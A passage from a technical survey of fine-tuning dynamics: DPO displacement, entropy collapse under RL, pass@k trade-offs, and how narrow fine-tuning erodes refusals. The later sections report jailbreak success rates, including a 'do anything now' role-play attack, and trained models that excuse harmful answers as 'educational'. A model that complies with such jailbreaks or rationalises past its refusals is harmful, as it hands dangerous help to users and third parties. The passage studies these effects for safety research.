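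The log-linear model can reproduce this. Suppose that a model can answer "No", "Never" or "Yes", and that its two features measure negation and emphasis. DPO trains it to prefer "No" to "Never". The update is (1, 0.5) − (1, 2) = (0, −1.5), so negation cancels and training only lowers the weight on emphasis:

| Answer | Features | Probability at the start | After one step | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
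| No (preferred) | (1, 0.5) | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Never (rejected) | (1, 2) | 0.01 | 0.001 | almost 0 |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

Each step here moves the feature weights by the full difference. "No" becomes far more probable relative to "Never", so the loss falls. But "No" also has some emphasis, so its score drops below that of "Yes".

Razin and colleagues found this in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt with one-token answers, first by SFT on the preferred token and then by DPO. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. When the two answers had opposite meanings, the preferred one could also lose probability,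 but mostly to harmless variants such as "yes" in lower case. Earlier work had attributed the effect to having many training examples or long answers, but this experiment had neither.

The same effect can damage safety behavior. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

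Cancellation can therefore both protect and harm a model. It protects the model when both answers share a foreign style that the model should not learn. But if both answers are refusals, the refusal cancels too, so the pair does not train the model to keep refusing.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the *CHES score*. They add up the model's internal representations over the tokens of each answer, giving vectors h⁺ and h⁻, and compute

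CHES = h⁺ · h⁻ − h⁺ · h⁺.

Applied to the features of "No" and "Never", the formula gives 2 − 1.25 = 0.75, which is the amount by which each step lowers the score of "No". In real datasets, the pairs for which the formula gave high values contributed most to displacement. Removing these pairs prevented the loss of refusals and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss function. A developer who uses DPO to teach refusals should therefore check that the preferred and rejected answers differ in whether they refuse, and should track the probability of the preferred answers as well as the margin.

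### Squeezing

Pushing down an answer can also change the probabilities of answers that have nothing in common with it. Suppose that each answer has its own adjustable score. Lowering the log-probability of one answer raises every other answer's score in proportion to its current probability. The table shows one such step, of size 1, applied to answer D:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
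| A | 60% | 68% |
| B | 30% | 25% |
| C | 9% | 6% |
| D (pushed down) | 1% | 0.2% |

D had only 1% to lose, so most of A's eight-point gain came from B and C. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the *squeezing effect*. It helps explain why both answers in a DPO pair can become less probable while the model's most probable answer becomes more so. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reproduces the effect in a simple classifier with fixed features.

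If A, B, C and D were complete answers and training raised C while lowering D, the side effects on the other scores would cancel. But a language model chooses one token at a time. Once the preferred and rejected answers diverge, the later tokens of the rejected answer follow text that the preferred answer doesn't contain, so nothing in the pair balances the downward push on them.

According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images and text, squeezing occurs when the rejected answer is an "easy negative", one the model can easily tell from the preferred answer. DPO reduces a pair's weight as its margin grows, but this often fails to suppress the push from such answers. Part of the reason is that DPO measures the margin relative to the reference model, so every pair starts at zero, however unlikely the rejected answer is. SimPO, which has no reference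 model, would give little weight to a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

These problems leave a fairly narrow range of useful pairs. The two answers should differ clearly in the behavior the developer wants to teach, and the rejected one should be something the model might still say. Wrong answers sampled from the current model meet the second condition, which is one advantage of fresh data. However, they can share useful steps with correct answers. Ren describes a related displacement effect in GRPO and proposes exempting some tokens in wrong answers from the penalty.

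### How the effect changes during training

The squeezing calculation covers a single update. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the result can't be extended to a whole training run, because later updates to preferred answers may undo the squeezing. They tested this by splitting each update into the part that makes answers more likely and the part that makes them less likely. At several points during training, they measured whether each part moved the model toward or away from the answers the finished model would give.

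They first took the measurement on a method that only pushes answers down, which developers use to make a model forget chosen information. The downward push consistently moved the model toward its final answers. They next measured DPO on UltraFeedback. On prompts like those in training, the push on preferred answers accounted for most of the movement toward the final answers. On a different set of requests for help, the push on preferred answers at first moved the model toward its final answers, while the push on rejected answers moved it away. Later the two effects reversed.

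A push could still be useful even when it worked against the final answers. Removing the rejected answers early in training lowered the model's win rate, and so did removing the preferred answers late. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that each part restrains the other. However, their improved version of DPO gradually shifts weight from the preferred answers to the rejected ones, and it beat standard DPO even though this shift weakens the same parts whose removal did harm. The benefit may therefore depend on how abruptly the balance changes. They measured the quality of replies, not forgetting, so it remains unknown whether the same restraint protects old abilities.

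Throughout PPO and GRPO training, raising the probability of better answers moved the model toward its final replies, while lowering the probability of worse ones moved it away by a similar amount. The cancellation argument would predict this, because good and bad answers from the same model share most of their features. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the downward push keeps the model exploring alternatives instead of settling early on answers that already earn a high reward.

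## Loss of variety in a model's outputs

A model can lose variety in its outputs while keeping its accuracy on every old test. Most tests score one answer per question, so they can't show that a model once solved a problem in several ways and now uses only one. RL often causes this loss of variety, even though it causes little forgetting by the usual measure.

### How rewards narrow a model's answers

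Because RL raises the scores of common correct answers fastest, these answers appear more often in the next batch, and their lead over rare ones grows. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps.

A single update can also raise entropy, depending on which answer it changes. Suppose a model gives three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and an update raises or lowers the score of one of them by 1:

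| Update | Shares afterwards | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.80 |
| Reward the most likely answer | 86%, 9%, 5% | 0.48 |
| Penalize the most likely answer | 46%, 36%, 18% | 1.03 |
| Reward the least likely answer | 60%, 17%, 23% | 0.95 |
| Penalize the least likely answer | 75%, 21%, 4% | 0.67 |

Negative weights therefore slow the loss of variety when the model's most likely answer is wrong, and speed it up when they make an already rare answer even less likely.

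*CE-GPPO* (2025) derives a formula for small updates:

change in entropy ≈ −Cov( log p(y), change in the score of y ).

Cov is the covariance over the model's own answers. When the most likely answer is rewarded, the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.31, close to the actual 0.32. In the simplest case, the policy gradient changes each score in proportion to p(y) · A(y), so entropy falls when likely answers tend to get more reward than unlikely ones. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which explains why entropy kept falling.

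Details of the training software also affect entropy. Adding the same amount to every weight cancels out only if answers are sampled from the model's exact distribution, but developers often exclude the least likely tokens. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) prove in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* that when these tokens are excluded, adding a positive amount to every weight lowers entropy. Even the choice to ignore overlong answers or count them as failures can determine whether entropy rises or falls.

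*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) found that GRPO removed nearly 90% of a model's entropy, while RLOO, which used each batch of answers only once, removed considerably less. Rounding can add to the collapse. GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by a set ratio, and rounding to bfloat16 makes that ratio look larger than it is, so unlikely tokens reach the limit too early. With higher precision, entropy rose instead of collapsing under DAPO, a relative of GRPO that allows larger increases. Some reported collapses may therefore come from the software and not from RL itself.

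### Trading entropy for reward

Cui and colleagues fitted a simple formula to RL runs that did nothing to preserve entropy. If H is the model's entropy and R its accuracy on the tests, then

R = −a · e^H + b,

where a and b are constants for a given model and setup. Since e^H is the equivalent number of equally likely options, accuracy rises in a straight line as the model's options run out. When only one is left, H is 0 and accuracy reaches its ceiling, b − a. According to *Entropy Collapse*, a set of online notes on the paper, the models used up 73% of their entropy in the first 200 steps and made 76% of their total gain.

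The formula describes two quantities that change together during training, so it can't show that losing entropy causes the gain. Cui and colleagues' remedies suggest that the same gain doesn't always require the same loss of entropy. Clip-Cov blocks updates to some of the tokens with high covariance, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page of documentation for RL software, reports that KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as under GRPO, measured after GRPO's entropy had leveled off. With a 32-billion-parameter model, KL-Cov also averaged 52.2 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.8 for GRPO. If both runs had followed the same curve, the one with more entropy would have scored lower.

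Work from 2026 further weakens the link between entropy and accuracy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports experiments on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in which Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and one of the highest accuracies, while KL-Cov kept more entropy but did not reach the best accuracy. The paper concludes that total entropy matters less than whether the variety is among correct or wrong answers. Petrenko and colleagues found that entropy over the whole run predicted accuracy better than entropy at the end. A late fall in entropy did little harm, probably because the model had already done most of its exploration.

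### One try or many

Researchers often detect lost variety with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose that one strategy solves 70% of a set of problems and a second strategy solves the other 30%. A model starts by using each strategy half the time, and RL then makes it use the first one 90% of the time:

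| Tries per problem | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 66% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 94% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 90% |

The trained model is better on the first try and worse from the third try onward. It can still use the second strategy but rarely does.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL models did better with few tries, but their starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. In one of the researchers' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

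The starting models' success seems to come from valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The starting model gave valid reasoning at least once for 24 of the 25 questions, and the RL model did so for 23.

Two of their tests suggest that variety isn't easy to restore or protect. In one, they raised the RL model's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, until its entropy matched the starting model's. Its pass@k improved only slightly, so the added randomness probably didn't bring back the missing strategies. In the other, they trained with a weak KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the starting model. This left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably, so such a penalty doesn't guarantee that the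 starting model's less common solutions survive.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that if every strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 must make at least one problem harder for the model. The starting model is certain to outperform the trained model at large k only if the starting model's hardest problems also depend on strategies that do worse than average overall. Liu shows that this reversal would not occur if the model learned each problem independently, so the loss is a form of interference between problems, much like forgetting. But the proof assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't show whether RL creates new ones.

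### Whether longer training adds new abilities

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL doesn't extend a model's abilities beyond those of its starting model. Several researchers reply that longer or different training can. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training favors solutions the model is already likely to produce, while prolonged training can make rare ones likely enough that it solves more problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable during training, but a growing number of other problems stopped being solved. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when a model solves new problems, and longer training doesn't reliably help.

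*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports evidence on both sides of whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems. With 64 tries at each problem, the starting model could already solve all 29 that RL seemed to have fixed. After the gains appeared to have stopped, 2,000 more training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the scoring ignored answer format. The model was still learning, but higher accuracy on the first try doesn't prove that it couldn't have solved the same problems before with more tries.

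Stronger evidence of expansion comes from other changes to the training:

- In *KARL* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, the trained model's best result in two tries beat its starting model's best in sixteen. Sixteen tries are too few to rule out a reversal later.
- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to a model that was still in pre-training, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. Running SFT first and then RL mainly made existing solutions more likely.
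- Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability before each of three rounds of RL. Across five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5.

The worked solutions can produce a first success on problems where every attempt in a GRPO group would otherwise fail, and RL then makes such successes more common. But the new ideas come from a teacher, so the result doesn't show that RL would have found them alone. On the current evidence, ordinary RL mostly shifts probability among solutions a model can already produce, though it can sometimes find new ones.

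### Solutions the model no longer starts

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied Countdown, where a program can list every valid solution. They sampled 320 answers per problem and measured what share of those solutions appeared. They trained one 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO and tested published checkpoints of another trained with GRPO:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of valid solutions found |
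|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

The PPO model found fewer solutions at step 275 than at step 50, but slightly more than before training, when fewer than 3% of its answers had a valid format. So RL first made many solutions available and later removed most of them. Comparing only the first and last models would not have shown this.

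Zhou and Li then tested whether the model could still produce the missing solutions. Each solution starts with a number and an operation, such as "4 ×". At step 275, the PPO model never produced 28 types of opening that it had used at step 50. When Zhou and Li supplied these openings, the model completed a valid solution 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% at step 50. It could still do the arithmetic but no longer generated those openings itself. Mixing the weights of some late layers with their step-50 values raised the share of solutions found by 37% without lowering pass@1.

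RL doesn't always narrow a model this much. Zhou and Li also measured how much the first calculation varied in OLMo-3 7B's solutions to ordinary mathematics problems. Its entropy was 1.19 after SFT, 1.27 after DPO and 1.14 after RL, while pass@64 rose from 78.1% to 82.8%.

### Imitation and confident conflicts

Imitation can preserve or destroy variety, depending on the training answers. Training on a single answer per problem provides no training signal for keeping alternatives. When Zhou and Li used SFT to teach Countdown, the model found 47.1% of the valid solutions after training with one solution per problem and 76.6% with eight.

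Entropy may also help identify which training tokens cause forgetting. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) call a training token a *confident conflict* when the model assigns nearly all the probability to a different token. Such conflicts are common in answers from other sources but rare in answers the model generates itself.

Suppose the model gives its favorite token 97%, the training token 1% and a third token 2%. SFT pushes the training token's score up by 0.99 and the favorite's down by 0.97. If the model had instead spread its probability evenly over twenty tokens, SFT would push the training token's score up by 0.95 and each of the others down by only 0.05. Diao and colleagues attribute the damage from conflicts to larger gradients, but by this calculation the gradient on the scores is only about 1.4 times as large in the first case. The bigger difference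 is that nearly all of the decrease falls on the model's favorite token instead of being spread over many tokens.

Their method, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT), multiplies each token's SFT loss by the model's entropy at that point, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight is about 0.05 in the first case and 1 in the second. They tested it on mathematics, medicine and tool use, and measured forgetting with MMLU, IFEval and a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to:

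| Model | Trained on | SFT gain | SFT drop | EAFT gain | EAFT drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | Mathematics | 1.1 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Mathematics | 22.7 | 3.2 | 21.7 | 1.1 |
| GLM4 9B | Mathematics | 5.6 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | Medicine | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | Tool use | 0.9 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 3.6 |

EAFT reduced forgetting in every row. The 32-billion-parameter model gives the best evidence because it learned a lot with both methods, while most of the other gains are small. That model still lost 5.1 points on MMLU, though improvement on the Chinese test partly offset this in the average.

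Diao and colleagues also left confident conflicts out of training, which nearly eliminated forgetting. But when they left out the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 65.6 in mathematics, below its 68.3 before training, so some of those tokens evidently matter for learning. EAFT has a similar limit because it preserves the model's confident predictions, including wrong ones, which makes it better for teaching new skills than for correcting false beliefs.

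### Whether lost variety causes forgetting

For RL, the evidence best supports treating entropy collapse as a separate loss that single-answer accuracy hides, rather than as a cause or accompaniment of forgetting. Petrenko and colleagues found that GRPO removed most of a model's entropy, while Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues found that it caused almost no forgetting. These were different runs, so the comparison is indirect. Yue and colleagues' results also suggest that the two losses are separate. A model trained by SFT on a stronger model's reasoning had a higher pass@k than its starting model at every k, so imitating another model can increase the range of problems a model solves, even though it often causes heavy forgetting.

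Collapse and forgetting may still occur together when a model trains repeatedly on a few saved answers, since the repetition could both narrow its replies and disturb its old abilities without one causing the other. EAFT's success doesn't show that falling entropy causes forgetting either, because the method uses entropy to measure the model's confidence before an update.

Loss of variety may still contribute to forgetting. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that RL lowered entropy on prompts both inside and outside the trained domain, though faster inside it. A direct test would be to run GRPO with and without entropy control, stop both runs at the same gain on the new task, and compare pass@1 and pass@k on old tasks.

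### Learning the next task

A model with less varied outputs may be harder to train on a new task. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, and also tried the reverse order. Models trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those trained with methods that preserved entropy did much better. The methods also differed during the second stage, so entropy at the start of that stage may not explain the whole gap.

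Too much SFT can have the same effect. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu gave two programming models between one and about six passes of SFT before applying GRPO. With more SFT, the Qwen model's best pass@10 during GRPO fell from 80.6% to 48.1%, and the checkpoints that scored highest before RL tended to score lowest after it. The DeepSeek model's checkpoints kept the same ranking after RL.

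Their explanation is that a collapsed model's answers are too similar for GRPO to compare usefully. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one and provide no training signal. A developer who plans to use RL after SFT should therefore choose a checkpoint by entropy or pass@k as well as accuracy.

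## What happens to safety behavior in narrow fine-tuning

A model can stop refusing harmful requests as a side effect of training on something unrelated. Methods that cause less forgetting should reduce this drift. A model can also start to misbehave because a bad teacher or a badly designed reward taught it to. A method that preserves other abilities may do little to prevent this, because the training directly removes the safety behavior.

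### Harmless examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Later researchers have used the paper's set of harmful requests, HEx-PHI, to measure the *attack success rate*, the share of such requests a model complies with.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how little data this takes. They ran SFT on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, using examples from Alpaca that contained neither harmful content nor refusals. With 100 examples, their five passes amounted to only 25 updates. The table shows percentages before training, after 100 examples and after 5,000:

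| Model | Weights trained | Attack success rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | All | 6.2 → 75.4 → 71.2 | 68.6 → 55.0 → 28.0 |
| Llama | LoRA | 6.2 → 2.4 → 44.8 | 68.6 → 68.2 → 65.3 |
| Qwen | All | 7.3 → 63.6 → 57.9 | 74.3 → 69.7 → 50.6 |
| Qwen | LoRA | 7.3 → 4.5 → 9.1 | 74.3 → 74.2 → 71.7 |

When training changed all the weights, 100 harmless examples were enough to make both models comply with most harmful requests. Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent this. Guo and colleagues trained versions of both models on about 10,000 refusals, until these versions refused every HEx-PHI request. After training on the same 100 Alpaca examples, the Llama version complied with 59.6% of the requests and the Qwen version with 67.5%.

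However, these training settings were harsh. The learning rate was ten times the one Chen and colleagues used for SFT on models of this size, and Llama also lost 14 points on MMLU. After 5,000 examples it scored 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had lost much of its general ability as well as its refusals.

The LoRA results are better evidence that refusals are especially fragile. With 5,000 examples, Llama's attack success rate rose by 39 points while its MMLU score fell by only three, so a test of general knowledge alone would not have revealed the loss of refusals. Qwen's refusals changed little under the same training, so the effect again depends on the model family.

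*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a similar loss on narrower data. LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, substantially weakened refusals in a Gemma model and a Llama model, though less than training on harmful data did.

### Why harmless data weakens refusals

One explanation is *gradient conflict*, in which some harmless examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones would, working against the earlier safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples whose updates least resembled those from harmful data. The attack success rate still rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. A second way of ranking the examples gave a rate of 66.7%. In the version with 10,000 extra refusals, the low-conflict examples from this second ranking did more damage than random ones (70.6% against 63.4%). Careful selection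 can reduce the damage somewhat, but ordinary drift is enough to cause most of it.

Guo and colleagues propose that safety training mainly connects a model's recognition of a harmful request to a refusal. Fine-tuning then disrupts this connection in the last layers, but the model still recognizes harmful requests.

Two of their measurements support this less than they seem to. After training on 100 examples, the probability of a refusal became 11 times as sensitive to small weight changes in part of the last layer, while the equivalent for science questions rose by a factor of only 1.2. But they calculated this sensitivity from ∇ log p of the refusal, which is close to zero when a refusal is almost certain and grows as it becomes less likely. A model that had stopped refusing for any other reason would probably show a similar rise. They also copied the last layer's activity from the safe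 model into the damaged one at the start of its reply, which restored 97% of the safe model's preference for refusing. This was almost guaranteed, because the last layer's activity largely determines the next token.

The earlier layers are more informative. Guo and colleagues converted the activity in each layer into scores for tokens that begin a refusal or an answer. In the damaged model, the refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, so the model had apparently kept some of what it needed to refuse. But the answer scores rose earlier and ended up higher.

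Refusals also came back quickly. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate down to zero after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000. Even without more training, starting the reply with an apology such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama version with 10,000 extra refusals. As with Zheng and colleagues' ten-example recovery, a few examples might just teach the model to refuse everything, and an opening apology already commits it to refusing. The general-ability tests in these experiments don't measure whether the repaired models also refuse harmless requests.

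It is still odd that training on everyday requests weakens refusals, since the models already answered such requests. A possible reason comes from the log-linear model, in which SFT pushes hardest on features of the training answers that the model's own answers lack. These may include how a reply begins. A model that learns to start answering every prompt immediately may skip the point at which it would have refused. This is only an inference, but it fits the effect of the opening apology.

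### Safety after reinforcement learning

If drift comes largely from imitating outside text, RL on a model's own answers should preserve refusals better. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, report that it does. They compared six models trained with RLVR and two trained with SFT against their starting models on five sets of harmful or sensitive prompts. One classifier scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 4, and another labeled each answer as harmful or not.

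After RLVR, the average harmfulness score changed by −0.019, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points. After SFT, the score rose by 0.83 and the share of harmful answers by 24.8 points.

The averages hide differences between the models. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on BeaverTails, which has 1,000 prompts and is by far the largest of the five sets:

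| Starting model | Further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, programming | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9 | 15.7 |
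| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 |

Harmful answers became more common in four of the six RLVR runs. They became less common in the other two, which began from Qwen2.5-Math, a specialized model that gave harmful answers to 63% of the prompts before training and so had little safety behavior to lose. The largest increase, in the 32-billion-parameter model, is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. That model changed little on the four smaller sets.

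Across all five sets, with every prompt counted equally, the three RLVR runs that started from instruction-trained models raised the share of harmful answers by about 2.3 points on average. RLVR therefore seems to weaken safety slightly, but the increase for the two SFT models was roughly ten times as large.

That comparison doesn't isolate the difference between SFT and RL either. Both SFT models learned from long reasoning traces written by another model, so their training answers differed from those of the RLVR models in source, length and content. The amount of learning may also have differed. Cho and colleagues stopped their RLVR runs early and describe the runs' effect on reasoning scores as neutral or modestly positive.

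Chen and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because both methods used the same training problems. The average drops after GRPO were near zero, so any large loss on the two safety tests would have to have been offset by gains on other tests. This supports the view that RL on a narrow task usually does little damage to refusals, though the averages can't show how much of SFT's larger drop came from the safety tests.

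### The covariance bound

Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why RLVR should preserve safety. In their theory, each reply follows one of several paths, or patterns of text. A path r has a fixed chance g(r) of succeeding at the task and a fixed chance s(r) of being safe. As in the RL target described earlier, each path's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times

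w(r) = exp( g(r)/β ).

The change in the share of safe answers to a prompt then obeys

|change in safety| ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E[w],

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's own paths for that prompt. The two sides are in fact equal, because the new share of safe answers is E[s·w]/E[w]. If success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

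Suppose that 80% of a model's answers to some prompt are safe, and that half of all its answers succeed. If 80% of the successful answers are safe too, RL leaves the share of safe answers at 80%. If only 70% of the successful answers are safe, compared with 90% of the unsuccessful ones, RL with a weak penalty lowers that share to about 70%.

The independence assumption is plausible for mathematics problems, where almost every answer is safe, but safety depends on how the model answers harmful requests, which are not part of the training. Cho and colleagues argue that the assumption holds if the reward is zero outside the trained task. The best model in their theory then answers harmful requests exactly as it did before. This requires that training on mathematics can leave the answers to every other prompt unchanged. Guo and colleagues' SFT results show that training on harmless prompts can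 change the answers to harmful ones, and the theory cannot rule out this kind of drift because it does not model it.

When success and safety are not independent, Cho and colleagues offer a worst-case limit:

|change in safety| ≤ √χ²(trained‖start).

Here χ² is another measure of distance between distributions, defined as the average of (p(trained)/p(start) − 1)² over the starting model's outputs. If RL makes a model always correct without changing the relative probabilities of its correct answers, the limit equals √(1/a − 1), where a is the starting accuracy. Safety can then change by up to 33 points in a model that starts at 90% accuracy, while at 50% or less the limit is at least 100 points and so doesn't rule out any change.

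The KL penalty probably doesn't explain the good results in Cho and colleagues' own runs either. They set β to 0.0001 for the smaller models and 0.001 for the larger one, far below 0.05, a value that already hardly limits accuracy. The small change in safety more likely comes from training on the models' own answers, or from less training.

### Long reasoning traces

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much reasoning traces contribute to SFT's effect on safety. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. One version of the data included the long reasoning before each solution, and the other kept only the step-by-step solution. When only the most harmful answers counted as successes, the attack success rate on HEx-PHI rose from 20.0% to 53.7% after training with the reasoning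 and to 23.3% after training without it. Two other base models showed the same contrast.

Imitating another model's mathematics was therefore not enough to cause most of this damage. This weakens Cho and colleagues' comparison, because SFT on shorter answers might have come much closer to RLVR. However, the model also learned far more from the reasoning traces. Its score on AIME, the mathematics competition, rose from 14.7% to 66.0% with them and only to 17.0% without. This larger gain in ability may have caused some of the loss of safety.

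Ren and colleagues suggest that training on the traces teaches a model to keep looking for a way past obstacles, and that it then treats refusal as another obstacle. After this training, the model often began with a warning, reasoned that the answer would serve "educational purposes" and then gave harmful details. Such rationalizing appeared in 67% of its replies to the harmful requests, compared with 31% after training without the traces and 6% before any training. Ren and colleagues detected it with fixed text-matching rules, which longer replies are more likely to trigger, so the real difference may be smaller.

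They also trained the same starting model with GRPO on the same problems, but they compared the two methods only on reasoning and general abilities, so they did not directly test how the methods differ on safety. Another limitation is that the starting model had no instruction training, whereas developers usually want to preserve refusals they have deliberately taught.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, found evidence that RL can go along with worse behavior. They compared released reasoning models with instruction-trained models. In one test the models continued the beginnings of toxic texts, and in another they responded to stereotyped statements. The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 and the percentage of responses that a language model judged to be discriminatory:

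| Models | Toxicity | Discriminatory responses |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained | 17.7 | 4.9 |
| GRPO | 31.4 | 14.4 |
| SFT on reasoning traces | 41.9 | 4.5 |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 10.5 |

The GRPO models were less toxic than the SFT models but gave the most discriminatory responses. The training method alone is a poor guide to toxicity, since the distilled models also learned by imitating reasoning traces but were only half as toxic as the other SFT models. The SFT models wrote the most toxic text, yet they refused 83% of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.5% for the instruction-trained models, so a test that only counted refusals could have made the SFT models look safer.

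These training runs were not matched. DeepScaleR, one of the three main GRPO models, came from RL on a model that its developers had already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so some of its faults may date from the earlier imitation. Consistent with this, Kini and colleagues measured similar values of KL(trained‖start) on the toxicity prompts for DeepScaleR (346) and a distilled model of the same size (357), with an instruction-trained model as the starting point for both. Their results are a good reason to test more than refusals after RL, but they don't show that RL caused the changes.

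### Six objectives on the same tasks

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained models with LoRA on mathematics, engineering, legal and cybersecurity questions, using the same training settings for six objectives:

- SFT
- DPO
- ORPO, which adds a preference between two answers to the SFT loss
- SFT with a KL penalty
- conditional fine-tuning, which labels training prompts as safe or unsafe
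- inoculation prompting, which openly asks for bad behavior in some training prompts

They then tried five jailbreaks on the trained models.

In short runs of 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the objectives barely differed in their effect on safety. As training on GSM8K continued, SFT and DPO made the 8-billion-parameter Llama model increasingly vulnerable to a jailbreak that asks it to play a character who can "do anything now". The increase was slower with the KL penalty and slowest with ORPO. Across five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, results grouped mostly by model in shorter runs but began to group by objective after 400,000 tokens.

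Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the objective has a large effect on safety in longer training. Their averages over all five jailbreaks and all lengths of training give weaker support. These are the attack success rates for the Llama model, in percent:

| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
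| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
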